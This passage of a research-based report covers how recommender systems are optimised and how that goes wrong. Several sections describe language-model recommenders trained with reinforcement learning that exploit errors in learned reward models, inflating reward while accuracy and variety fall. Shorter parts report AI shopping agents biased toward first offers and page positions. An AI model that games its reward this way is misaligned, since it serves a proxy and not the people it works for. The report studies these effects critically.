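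Live tests on the home feed ran for three to four weeks. The reward for later downloads and screenshots raised weekly active users by 0.1% and "successful sessions" by 0.36%. A session counts as successful if the user takes any action on a list that includes opening a Pin, so this measure is closer to engagement than to lasting value.

The penalty for abandoned Pins first used a one-second cut-off for everyone. The home feed's overall figures improved, but over a longer period retention and engagement fell among less active users. A shorter test that measured only totals would have missed this harm. For these users, a Pin opened for only half a second was already fairly likely to lead to something useful, so the penalty was discouraging recommendations that worked. The home feed was also drawing activity away from other parts of the app. After Pinterest lowered the cut-off to half a second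 for less active users and retuned the penalty's weight, successful sessions rose by 0.16% and activity trends were positive for both less active and more active users.

### Benefit or habit

A retention reward is the same for two people who open an app every evening, even if one cooks the recipes they find there and the other opens it without thinking and wishes they had stopped months ago.

Retention also misses some successes. A person who finds the right bathroom tiles on Pinterest and stops looking has got what they came for, but is recorded as a lost user. Retention can also count failures as successes. People typically return about 2.2 hours sooner after sessions longer than five minutes than after shorter ones. As part of their argument, Wang and colleagues treat this earlier return as a step toward retention, but it could equally be a sign of compulsion.

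Kleinberg and colleagues' model still gives the best argument for retention, because opening an app is usually a more deliberate choice than watching one more video. But the argument is weakest for habitual users, who may open the app without deciding anything.

The return question has the same weakness, since it measures whether people expect to return, not whether they want to. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that next-day visits and a 14-day test don't establish longer-term value to users. Neither company's study collected the evidence needed to separate benefit from habit, such as whether people are glad they came back or what they choose after some time away.

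### How a recommender drifts toward overrated items

Generative recommenders have a further problem because they can propose items the platform has never shown to the user. Developers often score these items with a reward model, a learned model that predicts how good a recommendation is. The reward model may be the shop's existing ranking model or an older recommender, and it is usually frozen so that it no longer learns.

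Training begins with supervised learning on users' histories and continues with reinforcement learning, most often group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The recommender generates a group of items for one user, and the reward model scores each item. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes the recommender more likely to generate the items with above-average scores and less likely to generate the others.

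Here is an invented group for someone who has just bought running shoes.

| Item | Starting chance | True value | Reward model's score | Result in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running socks | 40% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Water bottle | 30% | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.53 |
| Running belt | 25% | 0.4 | 0.4 | −1.07 |
| Phone charger | 5% | 0.1 | 0.9 | +1.60 |

The reward model scores every item correctly except the charger, which it overrates because the shop used to show chargers mainly to people who were looking for one, and nearly all of them bought one. The recommender rarely suggests the charger at first, but each time it does, training raises the charger's probability, so it appears in more groups. If that probability reaches 50% and the other items' probabilities shrink in proportion, the average score rises from 0.54 to 0.71 while the average true value falls from 0.50 to 0.31.

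This can happen even when the errors are rare. If a reward model scores 99% of a catalogue correctly, training still pushes the recommender toward whichever items in the other 1% the model overrates most.

### When the reward rose and accuracy fell

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) observed this pattern offline in *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation*. With their method, ReRe, they trained a language model to recommend industrial and scientific products from Amazon's review data. They tested it by hiding the next product each person had chosen and checking whether it appeared in the model's top ten.

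| Reward during training | Hidden product in top ten |
|---|---|
| 1 for the product the person chose, 0 for any other | 17.05% |
| The same, with larger penalties for wrong products the model thought likely | 17.07% |
| Similarity in meaning to the product the person chose | 5.87% |
| Score from SASRec, an older recommender | 8.89% |

The last two rewards kept rising as accuracy fell. SASRec on its own put the hidden product in the top ten for 10.88% of people, so a language model trained to score well with SASRec did worse than SASRec itself. The test is harsh on the similarity reward because it counts a nearly identical drill bit as a miss, even though it may be a good recommendation. This objection applies less to the SASRec result.

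Kong, Sheng and colleagues (2025) also found in *MiniOneRec* that accuracy dropped significantly when they added SASRec's scores to the reward. They noted that the reward kept rising, and they suggested reward hacking as the explanation but did not test it. Four people worked on both papers, and both used Amazon data, so this is closer to a repeat than to independent confirmation.

A year later, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, asked which part of such a score the recommender exploits. They split it in two:

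score for this user and item = the item's average score across users + this user's difference from that average

Suppose a bestselling shampoo has an average score of 7 and a niche one has an average of 3, and a particular user's scores are 8 and 6. The bestseller has the higher full score, but the niche shampoo is further above its average (+3 versus +1) because it suits this user unusually well. A recommender rewarded on the full score can therefore do well by learning a few items with high averages, without learning much about individual users' preferences.

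To test this, the researchers trained the same starting model with several rewards, again using SASRec and Amazon data. They counted how many different products the model ranked first across the 15,750 test users for beauty products and the 19,679 for sports.

| Reward | Beauty: products in first place | Beauty: hidden item in top ten | Sports: products in first place | Sports: hidden item in top ten |
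|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1,317 | 8.51% | 840 | 4.73% |
| Random numbers | 1,313 | 8.49% | 840 | 4.76% |
| Match with the actual choice, plus ranking penalties | 1,659 | 8.76% | 788 | 4.95% |
| SASRec score | 837 | 8.43% | 169 | 4.18% |
| Item average only | 32 | 3.18% | 15 | 3.06% |
| Score minus item average | 1,830 | 8.13% | 699 | 4.33% |
| The same, divided by the item's standard deviation | 1,915 | 8.18% | 1,652 | 4.64% |

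The random reward changed almost nothing, so reinforcement learning doesn't narrow recommendations by itself. SASRec put 3,407 different products in first place when it ranked the beauty catalogue directly, so it doesn't simply give everyone the same ones. Training on item averages alone produced an extreme collapse in variety, and removing the averages restored much of it. Li and colleagues say the averages contribute to the narrowing but don't claim they explain all of it.

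On beauty products, the SASRec reward removed about 480 products from first place while overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed it. Most shoppers would have missed it too, but for those whose next purchase was moderately popular, the hit rate fell by 9–56%, depending on the dataset and the type of product code.

The remedies require little extra computation, since the averages are computed only once, but they fix variety more reliably than accuracy. In the table, both leave accuracy below the starting model's. When each product had a single unique code instead of several codes describing its content, both remedies beat the starting model on accuracy, though the simpler one then left fewer products in first place than at the start. A penalty on popular products also did well in beauty, with 1,377 products in first place and an accuracy of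 8.52%. Multiplying the penalty for departing from the starting model by ten, a common safeguard against reward hacking, only raised the number of products in first place from 837 to 847.

### When the training method is at fault

A drop in accuracy during this kind of training isn't always caused by the reward model. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several training algorithms using the same frozen reward model. With one type of recommender, the hit rate under GRPO fell more than two percentage points below its best on all three Amazon datasets. The researchers' own algorithm, which limits the size of each update, remained stable.

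They trace the problem to items that score below the group's average. GRPO multiplies its correction for each item by the ratio of the item's current probability to its probability under the last saved copy of the recommender. If an item's probability has risen from 0.1% to 5%, that ratio is 50, and a few such items can dominate the training. In repeated runs, 75 of 88 collapses included a loss of more than two points in a single pass through the data, which looks more like a sudden breakdown than a gradual drift toward overrated products.

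The same experiments partly support the use of learned rewards. With the stable algorithm, one recommender's hit rate on toys rose from 5.71% to 7.92%. The reward was coarse, giving 1 to the five best-scoring candidates out of 32 and 0 to the rest, and supervised training continued alongside it. Both choices probably limited how much the recommender could gain from the exact size of an error in the learned reward.

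### Using the reward only where it helps

In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured how often a reward model is worth following at JD.com, a large Chinese online retailer. Their reward model was the part of the retailer's ranking model that predicts clicks. For each shopper, the recommender generated 50 candidates, and the researchers compared the recommender's ranking of the product the shopper chose with the reward model's ranking of it.

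On average, the reward model moved that product up by only half a place. In the 42% of cases where the recommender had ranked it outside the top third, the reward model moved it up 11 places, from about 30th to 19th. A random order would also have moved it up, to around 25th, but 19th is clearly better than that, so the reward model's ranking provides some useful information in these cases.

Their method, AdaGRPO, uses the reward only when a training example passes two checks. First, the recommender must have ranked the right product outside its top third, which shows that it handles the example poorly. Second, the reward model must rank that product in its own top third and rank five products generated for other shoppers below 45th place. If an example fails either check, AdaGRPO uses it only for ordinary supervised learning. When the researchers applied similar checks to their 50-candidate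 lists, about 12% of cases passed.

In offline tests, training on the reward alone raised the average predicted click score of the top ten from 0.198 to 0.216, but it lowered the hit rate from 11.01% to 10.39% and raised the share of generated codes that match no product from 0.08% to 0.89%. A fixed mixture of reward and supervised learning ended at a hit rate of 11.06%. AdaGRPO ended at 11.63%, with 0.27% of its codes invalid. The paper's headline figure of 12.18% is AdaGRPO's peak during training.

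Xu and colleagues report an overall gain of 0.57 percentage points over the fixed mixture. When they divide the test cases into five equal groups by difficulty, however, the gains in those groups average about 0.05 points. These figures are inconsistent, so the breakdown is weak support for their explanation that the method helps most on moderately hard cases.

AdaGRPO's checks show only that the reward model rates one known product sensibly, but training then relies on the model's scores for 50 generated products, most of which have no recorded response from that shopper. The researchers used only one week of training data, partly because larger amounts had triggered reward hacking under standard GRPO, and they say a robust remedy is still under development.

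### Live tests at JD.com

Evidence from live shoppers is much more limited. AdaGRPO ran for about a week in March and raised product-page views by 0.43% and time spent by 0.23% relative to the model then in use. Shoppers also clicked on slightly more product categories, which is some evidence that the reward wasn't narrowing what they saw. The fixed mixture had run for two weeks earlier that month, with no significant change in product-page views or time spent. The two tests used different control groups and dates, so the difference in their results could partly reflect what people were shopping for at the time.

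Another JD.com team removed the reward model in *OxygenREC-v2* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They reward the recommender for generating the codes of products that shoppers went on to click, add to the basket or buy. Earlier codes, which fix the broad category, count for more. If each code counts half as much as the one before, a product that matches the first two of three codes gets 0.86 of the full reward.

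In the offline comparison, a learned reward raised the share of cases with a correct first item from 4.62% to 5.54%, but the share with a correct item anywhere in the top 512 fell slightly, from 43.24% to 43.09%. The new system reached 5.64% and 44.14%. However, before any reinforcement learning, it had also been trained to generate different products depending on whether the shop wanted a click or an order. That training had already raised the top-512 figure to 43.82%, so the new reward does not account for the whole gain.

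The team reports live tests on six parts of the shop, each lasting five to eight days. Five tested the earlier training, and only one tested the new reward. In that test, the value of sales rose by 4.3%, just within the usual limit for statistical significance, while the rise in the share of users who bought something was not significant. The test compared the new system with the model in production, so no live test has yet compared a learned reward directly with its replacement. Without a reward model, the recommender has no scoring errors to exploit, but it is again rewarded for clicks and purchases.

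## Purchases, advertising and harmful products in online retail

Buying something takes more thought than clicking on it, so a recommender that learns from purchases might seem to avoid much of the trouble with engagement. But a shop earns more from some purchases than from others, and it learns about the bad ones late or never. Its ranking score is roughly

score = P(purchase) × margin + P(click) × advertising fee

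The margin is what the shop keeps from a sale, and the fee is what sellers of sponsored products pay for each click. This is a weighted sum like X's, with amounts of money as weights.

Suppose a shop has one slot to fill with one of two pairs of headphones, A or B. Pair A is sponsored and looks better in the photographs than it sounds. When a buyer returns a pair, the shop loses its margin and spends $6 on handling, and the buyer goes to trouble equivalent to a $4 loss. For buyers who keep their headphones, the value exceeds the price by $5 for A and $12 for B.

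| Per 10,000 showings | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 500 | 400 |
| Margin at the time of sale | $4,000 ($8 each) | $3,600 ($9 each) |
| Advertising income | $400 (800 clicks at $0.50) | $0 |
| **Total the ranking counts** | **$4,400** | **$3,600** |
| Returns | 125 | 20 |
| Shop's income after returns | $2,650 | $3,300 |
| Net benefit to buyers | $1,375 | $4,480 |

The shop shows A, although B would leave buyers more than three times better off and earn the shop more. A's extra sales look like a success until the returns arrive, which can take weeks.

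A shop can train another model to predict returns and subtract their cost from the score. This helps only if unhappy buyers send things back. If 65 of A's 125 disappointed buyers keep the headphones, A earns $3,560 after returns and again earns more than B. Complaints are even less reliable. Someone whose charger overheats after a year may throw it away or write to the manufacturer, and the shop's data will still show a successful sale.

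### Personalised rankings against bestseller lists

*Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, by Donnelly and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to measure how much shoppers lose when a shop also ranks for profit. The researchers used a randomised experiment by a large online retailer to compare personalised rankings with a uniform ranking based on bestsellers. Personalisation made people search more and buy more.

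More searching and buying could mean that shoppers found things they liked, or that the shop had become better at selling. Donnelly and colleagues therefore estimated consumer surplus, roughly the difference between what a product is worth to its buyer and what the buyer pays, by modelling how people search through a ranked list and choose from it. They also used the model to infer what the retailer's algorithm was optimising for. The algorithm put some weight on profitability, but personalised rankings still raised consumer surplus substantially. The researchers suggest that a retailer may prioritise its customers in order to keep them and grow.

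The gain is relative to a bestseller list, so it doesn't show that the weight on profit is harmless. If the average shopper got $10 of surplus from the bestseller list, $13 from the retailer's ranking and $14 from a ranking without the profit term, personalisation would help shoppers but the profit term would still cost them $1 on average. The gain is also an average across shoppers, and *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) describes the gains in this experiment as uneven. A person whose tastes match the bestsellers has little to gain from personalisation and may have to scroll further to find those bestsellers.

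Estimates of surplus based on choices can also be unreliable, because a model that infers what people value from what they buy will count a misleading photograph of headphones as a reason to like them. Returns are a useful check. *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) uses returns data from Wayfair, an American furniture retailer where Zuber works. In a two-year experiment on 9 million consumers, which began in January 2020, one group saw rankings based on their own browsing and the other saw bestsellers. Shoppers with personalised rankings were 10% less likely to return what they bought and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category.

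Wayfair's finding of fewer returns is some of the strongest evidence that personalisation leads to better purchases as well as more of them. A similar experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese retailer, lasted only seven hours, too short to observe most returns. Wayfair's figures may understate the effect on shoppers who saw personalised results, because everyone saw the same ranking on a first visit, before Wayfair knew anything about them. However, the ranking could still take profit into account even though returns fell. The result also may not carry over to a $9 phone case, because a sofa is expensive enough that people probably complain about a bad one.

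Shops also keep much of the benefit from recommendations. *Economic Benefits of Product Recommendations to Consumers* (Wan, Kumar and Li, 2020) describes a field experiment in which recommendations created a surplus worth 3.8% of sales. The retailer received two-thirds of it as extra revenue, and consumers got the rest, about 1.3% of sales, through lower prices. Consumers can do worse when a shop's operator cares mainly about revenue. The UK Government's *Testing the impact of algorithmic rankings on consumer choice* (2024) found that commercially focused rankings led people to overspend in a simulated shop.

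### What happens when sellers change their prices

*Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (2022) finds that a ranking designed for revenue, the number of transactions or consumer welfare does only slightly worse on the other two. The analysis holds prices fixed, but on many platforms independent sellers set the prices and can change them in response to the ranking.

A personalised ranking can correctly predict which product a shopper prefers and still let the seller charge more, because it hides competing products. Suppose a traveller values a beach hotel at $200 a night and a city hotel at $170. If both appear near the top and the city hotel charges $100, the beach hotel can't charge more than $130 without losing the booking, so the traveller gets a surplus of at least $70. A ranking that has learned that the traveller loves beaches may move the city hotel to the third page. If the beach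 hotel then raises its price to $160, the traveller still books it, but the surplus falls to $40.

Kaye (2025), in *The Personalization Paradox*, estimated the size of this effect with data from Expedia, the travel site. Expedia had shown some users hotels in random order as an experiment, which helped to separate a hotel's appeal from the advantage of its position in the list. Kaye used these data to train four rankings, each using more personal information than the one before, with past purchases included in the last. Kaye then simulated how travellers and hotels would respond.

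In a simulation of hotel bookings, personalised rankings raised consumer surplus by 2.3% of booking revenue when prices were fixed. When hotels adjusted their prices, the most personalised ranking lowered consumer surplus by 5% of booking revenue, while hotel profits rose by 4.9% and the number of bookings fell by 4.5%. Travellers lost $1.90 for every dollar that hotels gained. Each hotel charged all guests the same price, but raised it because the travellers who now saw the hotel were less inclined to go elsewhere.

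No one has observed this sequence on a live site, and it depends on hotels working out the most profitable response to a new ranking. Hotels change prices often and have limited rooms, so the effect could be much smaller for products whose prices rarely change. Even so, an ordinary A/B test would measure the better matches but miss any resulting price increase. If a shop gives personalised rankings to half its visitors for two weeks, both halves see the same prices, and any later increase affects both groups.

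### More variety for each buyer, less for the market

Personalisation at Wayfair made products from smaller and niche sellers 15% more likely to appear at the top of ranking pages, while the fifty most popular dining chairs fell to a median position of 74. These results seem to contradict an older argument that recommenders concentrate sales on already popular products.

Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, argued that collaborative filters, which recommend what similar customers viewed or bought, have little basis for recommending a product with few past sales, however good it is. In a simplified example, two products are equally appealing, the shop recommends whichever has sold more, and 30% of buyers take the recommendation while the rest choose evenly between the two. The leader then gets 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 65% of sales, and keeps its lead only because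 it got ahead early.

*Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* also explains why shoppers may not notice that sales are becoming more concentrated. Suppose four people each buy a book on a different subject, and a recommender then suggests the same thriller to all four, who buy it. Each person now reads two kinds of book instead of one, but the thriller makes up half of all sales, whereas each book made up a quarter before.

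*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) reports an experiment on the Canadian website of one of North America's five largest retailers. For two weeks in August 2013, the site randomly assigned 1.14 million visitors to see no recommendations, a panel based on what other people had viewed, or a panel based on what they had purchased. The purchase-based panel had a stronger effect on sales concentration than the view-based panel.

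| | No recommendations | Purchase-based recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Top subcategory's share of purchases | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| Top five subcategories' share | 10.0% | 14.5% |
| Top quarter's share | 81.5% | 84.0% |
| Subcategories that share buyers with the top one | 43 | 61 |

The researchers treat the last row as evidence that people explored more widely, because more of them combined the top subcategory with something else. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a subcategory with two and a half times the share of purchases will tend to share buyers with more of the others, even if nobody becomes more adventurous. The average number of these links also rose across the top half of subcategories, from 5.2 to 7.5, which is harder to explain this way. Lee and Hosanagar found no clear change when they measured the variety of each person's purchases directly, but most buyers had bought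 only one item, so there was little variety to measure.

Recommendations increased sales of less popular products, but these products lost market share because sales of popular ones grew faster. For example, if a niche product's sales rise from 100 to 104 while all other sales rise from 900 to 990, its share drops from 10% to 9.5%. Total Retail's *When a Website Tells You What to Buy, Does it Work?* reports a similar pattern at another American retailer, where recommendations raised revenue by 11% on average and by more than 18% for the most popular products.

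The results from Canada and Wayfair are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Lee and Hosanagar compared recommendations with no recommendations, whereas Korganbekova and Zuber compared personalised rankings with a bestseller list, which is about as concentrated as a ranking can be. Wayfair's system also used each person's browsing history to find products. When Korganbekova and Zuber simulated a browser rule that deletes this history after seven days of inactivity, the accuracy of the system's predictions fell by nearly half. The rankings again favoured popular products, and smaller sellers lost 8.6% of their revenue. Estimated consumer surplus fell from $25 to $18. The platform's immediate profit hardly changed, partly because larger sellers' products are cheaper to ship, so a shop that tracked only its profit would have had little reason to fix the problem.

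### Dangerous products and products bought together

In September 2017, Channel 4 News reported that Amazon's British site was suggesting ingredients for explosives as items "frequently bought together". Amazon said it was reviewing its website to make sure it presented such products appropriately. The writer Maciej Cegłowski objected that hobbyists were far more likely than terrorists to buy these products, and that the report had made ordinary chemistry supplies sound sinister.

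Cegłowski may well have been right about who was buying, but the recommender could not have distinguished one kind of buyer from another. A simple co-purchase statistic divides the number of orders that contain two products by the number expected if people bought them independently. If 20 out of 100,000 orders contain a certain chemical and 50 contain a certain piece of equipment, the expected number with both is 20 × 50 / 100,000 = 0.01. If six orders actually contain both, the pair is 600 times as common as expected. Batteries appear in 5,000 orders, so the expected number with both batteries and the chemical is one. If two orders contain both, that pair is only twice as common as expected.

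The strongest links therefore often involve obscure products that a few people buy for the same purpose, and six orders can be enough to create one. As Lee and Hosanagar point out, collaborative filters don't use any information about what a product is. This formula doesn't distinguish a tent and its pegs from two chemicals that are dangerous together. A minimum number of joint orders would remove some accidental pairs, but it would also remove useful suggestions for unusual products and wouldn't stop a dangerous combination that many people buy. To block such combinations, the shop needs to maintain a list of products it won't recommend together, or at all.

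Recommendations based on users' behaviour can also spread health misinformation. Juneja and Mitra (2021), in *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation*, found that 10.47% of Amazon's results for vaccine-related searches promoted misinformation. Amazon tended to rank these above products that debunked it. The researchers then created accounts with different histories. Accounts that had acted on misleading products received more misinformation in their recommendations than accounts that had acted on neutral or debunking ones. Clicking on a misleading product was enough to change an account's homepage, and it had a larger effect than showing an intention to buy the product.

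Amazon has sometimes stopped recommending a product without removing it from sale. Internal emails published by the chair of the US House Judiciary Committee in 2024 describe a "Do Not Promote" setting that Amazon applied in March 2021 to books whose main purpose was to persuade readers that vaccines were unsafe or ineffective. According to the emails, the setting was requested because of criticism from the Biden administration, and the committee's chair presented this as government censorship. The setting keeps a book available to people who search for it but off other people's pages. It applies only to books that someone has already identified, and the emails don't show how much it reduced exposure.

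There is less research on harm in online retail than on social media. Juneja and Mitra's audit used automated accounts, so it measured what Amazon displayed, not what anyone believed or did afterwards. Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users what they thought of each tweet, but the retail experiments mostly count purchases, and the Wayfair study had to infer satisfaction from returns and repeat orders. Because products have prices, retail researchers can put a monetary value on some benefits much more easily than social media researchers can. But injuries are rare, happen away from the site and may take months to appear, so even an experiment with millions of shoppers could miss a dangerous recommendation.

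### When an AI assistant does the choosing

A shopping assistant built on a language model can answer questions, narrow a catalogue to a few products or place the order itself. Even answering questions affects sales. Columbia Business School reports field experiments at an international online retailer in which a chatbot that helped people before they bought raised sales by 16.3% and the share of visits that ended in a purchase by 21.7%. If both figures cover the same visitors, the average purchase became about 4% smaller, so the chatbot seems to have persuaded more people to buy without steering them to more expensive products. Neither figure measures whether the purchases were good ones.

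When an AI assistant chooses what to buy, the shop's ranking is one of the inputs to its choice. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop, randomly varied its products' position, price, rating, reviews and labels, and had several AI models buy from it. The models chose cheaper and better-rated products more often, as people do, but the strength of these preferences varied sharply between models. All the models favoured the top row of the page, but they favoured different columns. They were more likely to choose a product that the platform endorsed and less likely to choose one marked as sponsored.

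The assistants' aversion to sponsored products could protect shoppers from pair A in the headphone example, but it would also give the shop a reason to make advertisements harder for an assistant to recognise, or to sell endorsements instead. Small changes to a product's description could also give it a much larger share of the assistants' purchases, so sellers have a new reason to adjust their descriptions.

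The bias can be large. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft simulated a market where AI agents for customers dealt with AI agents for businesses. The customers' agents strongly favoured the first acceptable offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. The simulation covered services and orders, and newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, so the figures are weak evidence of how a current assistant would choose headphones. The disagreement between models may matter for longer. If most shoppers used the same assistant, its bias towards one part of the page would shift sales across the whole shop, whereas the differing habits of millions of people partly cancel out.

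## How recommendations shape the data the system learns from

A shop that never recommends a pair of headphones learns almost nothing about how many people would have bought them. Researchers call this distortion in the shop's data "exposure bias". Retraining the system on those data creates a feedback loop that can perpetuate an error.

Suppose a system has one slot and two items, and always shows the item with the higher estimated click rate. People click A on 50% of showings and B on 60%, but the system has to estimate these rates from past clicks. So far A has 5 clicks from 10 showings, while B by chance has only 2 from 5. The estimates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the system shows A, and only A's estimate changes. A thousand showings later, A's estimate is probably still close to 0.5, and B's is still 0.4, based on the same five showings. On average, the system gets 100 fewer clicks per thousand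 showings than it would by showing B.

The system will show B again if unlucky results for A also push its estimate below 0.4. This eventually happens in about 35% of cases. In the other 65%, the system never shows B again, however long it runs.

More data doesn't help, because all of it is about A. The system also looks accurate, because it predicts a click rate of 50% for A and the log shows 50%. Overestimates don't last as long. If B had started with 5 clicks from 5, the system would have shown it often, and its estimate would have fallen towards its true click rate of 60%. The errors that remain are therefore mostly underestimates of items the system has rarely shown. Correcting them requires deliberate exploration or a statistical reweighting of the log.

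### A campaign to send people to bed

A short-video platform seems to have corrected an error of this kind by accident. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a randomised experiment in which the platform tried to reduce late-night viewing. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of short videos in which celebrities urged viewers to get some rest. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week and overall use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

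Luo and colleagues think the system had underestimated some people's interest in celebrity videos and had therefore shown them too few to correct the estimate. The reminders supplied the missing data, and the system kept recommending related videos after the campaign. The random assignment establishes that the campaign increased use, but the evidence for this explanation is less direct. Some people may instead have got into the habit of staying up. If the explanation is right, people slept less because the system became better at predicting what they would watch.

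### Popularity, narrowing and changing interest

Popularity bias means that items gain more exposure because they already had some, as the early leader did in the example based on *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*.

A filter bubble is a narrowing of what one person sees. Suppose someone likes jazz and football equally but happens to click two football clips in their first session. Their feed may become 90% football, although they would still enjoy jazz just as much.

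If a month of football recommendations makes a person lose interest in jazz, their taste has changed as well as their feed. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "echo chamber" for this effect, in which repeated exposure to something strengthens or weakens a person's interest in it. Elsewhere the term usually means a group of people who mostly hear opinions like their own.

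Each of these can happen without the others. Bestsellers can come to dominate a shop's sales even while every shopper sees more variety than before. Putting jazz back in someone's feed would end the filter bubble immediately, but it might do little if that person no longer likes jazz.

### More alike, but no better off

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated the feedback loop with users whose tastes never change. Each simulated community had 100 users, and ten new items arrived at every step. Users chose one item at a time, based on how much they expected to like it and its place in the list. An item in tenth place kept only about 16% of its appeal, so an item worth 0.9 to the user scored 0.14 in tenth place, below an item worth 0.2 in first place.

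The researchers compared four common kinds of recommender with a random order and with an ideal recommender that knew everyone's tastes. To measure how alike two users were, they divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one had chosen. Two people who chose ten items each, with five in common, would score 5/15, or 0.33.

When the recommenders trained only once, similar users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the difference then faded. When the recommenders retrained at every step on all the data so far, the difference kept growing for all of them except the random order, with no matching gain in the value users got from their choices. Users who got less value from their items had generally become more like their nearest neighbour, so some people fared worse than the averages suggested.

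Popularity bias varied separately from how similar users became. Matrix factorization, which matches users to items using lists of numbers, much as X's retrieval step does, made users about as similar as a content-based recommender did. But it spread their choices much less evenly across the catalogue.

Chaney and colleagues also warn that offline tests on data logged from an existing recommender favour new recommenders that resemble the old one. The hidden-product tests on Amazon data could have the same problem, because Amazon's recommendations influenced what customers bought.

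### When exposure feeds interest

Jiang and colleagues let tastes change. In their simulation, a user's interest in an item is a number μ, and

chance of a click = 1/(1 + e^(−μ))

An interest μ of 0 gives a 50% chance of a click, and an interest of 1 gives 73%. Each click raises μ by a small step δ, and each showing without a click lowers it by δ. If δ is 0.01 and μ starts at 1, clicks are more likely than non-clicks, so this mild liking tends to grow stronger. After 100 showings, μ averages about 1.55 and the chance of a click is about 83%. If μ starts at −1, the mild dislike tends to grow stronger instead, and the chance of a click falls from 27% to about 17%.

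Jiang and colleagues call a user's interest in an item degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from where it began. Weakly degenerate interest eventually passes any given limit but may come back, while strongly degenerate interest moves towards an extreme and stays away. They prove sufficient conditions for each kind when the system never stops showing the item.

Weak degeneracy requires only that there is always a chance of a further rise above some level of interest, and of a further fall below it. An interest that rose or fell with equal probability at each showing would meet this condition, even though exposure would not reinforce it. Strong degeneracy also requires that the steps have a maximum size and that interest, once high enough, rises on average by at least some fixed amount per showing, and falls likewise once low enough. Strong degeneracy describes a runaway loop, and whether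 it occurs depends on how people respond. If a person's next level of interest is always 0.9 times the present one plus 0.2, it settles at 2 wherever it starts, and no recommender can push it to an extreme.

The researchers then simulated a user choosing from 100 items, five of which were shown at each of 5,000 steps. Each item had its own δ, drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01. They compared five ways of choosing which items to show. In a further test, they kept adding new items.

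| Method | Items it shows | Speed of drift | Growth in the catalogue that stopped the drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal oracle | Those with the largest δ | Fastest | None tested |
| Oracle | Those the user likes most now | Second | None tested |
| Thompson sampling | Those with the highest random draws from plausible click rates | Third | In proportion to time |
| Upper confidence bound | Any never shown, then those with high or uncertain click rates | Fourth | With the square root of time |
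| Random | Any | Slowest | With the square root of time |

All the methods except the random one soon narrowed to the five items that reinforced interest most. The oracle, which knew the user's current interests perfectly, made those interests drift faster than methods that learned from clicks. Adding a little randomness to the oracle sped up the drift further, because it uncovered items that reinforced interest more strongly. Only larger amounts slowed the drift. The optimal oracle chooses items by how quickly they change the user, which a system could learn to do if its reward favoured that.

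About half the simulated items have a negative δ, which means a click lowers the user's interest in the item and a refusal raises it. This pulls interest back towards the middle, so the paper's claim that interest in every item moves to an extreme can't be true of these items.

Jiang and colleagues recommend continual exploration and a catalogue that grows at least in proportion to time, so that the system can limit how often it shows any one item. This remedy is incomplete because a gambler's interest in casinos can still grow on a video app that never repeats a clip but receives new casino clips every day. Their model does not capture this because it treats items as unrelated.

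### When a recommender amplifies a preference

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, make the same criticism. They model a recommender that uses matrix factorization, so a response to one casino clip changes the scores of similar clips. The system converts each item's score into a predicted chance that the user will like it. Their main assumption is that the real chance is always somewhat more extreme than the prediction. With the sensitivity they use in most of their simulations, an item with a predicted chance of 67% has a real chance of 83%, and one at 33% has a real chance of 17%. As the system adjusts its scores to match the user's responses, the real chances become more extreme again. The gap is small for very high or low scores, where the user's opinion is already firm.

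If the items vary in every feature the recommender system uses, its estimate of a user's preferences provably grows stronger at every update, unless the system starts by treating the user as having no preferences at all. In simulations, the recommendations concentrated on a few favoured items faster when the system chose less randomly, and preferences grew faster in more sensitive users. When a user had some initial liking for a rare kind of problematic content, the system moved through borderline items to showing more and more of that content, even when it made up only 0.1% of the catalogue.

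The result depends largely on the assumption, which defines the user's taste as lying further out than the system's prediction. The model doesn't cover someone with settled tastes whom the system had merely misjudged. The proof also gives no rate for the growth, which could be too slow to matter.

Kalimeris and colleagues ran a live test on Facebook's video recommendations. They identified people whose recommended videos had averaged more than 25% borderline nudity over a week. For about 37,000 of these people, they cut the scores of such videos to a tenth. Over three weeks, this group saw less and less borderline nudity compared with a similar group whose scores stayed the same, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The researchers take this as evidence that the echo chamber had been a bad experience. It is good evidence that the system had been showing these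 people too much borderline material, but the result would look the same if their tastes had never changed and the system had overestimated their interest from the start.

### Following real people's histories on YouTube

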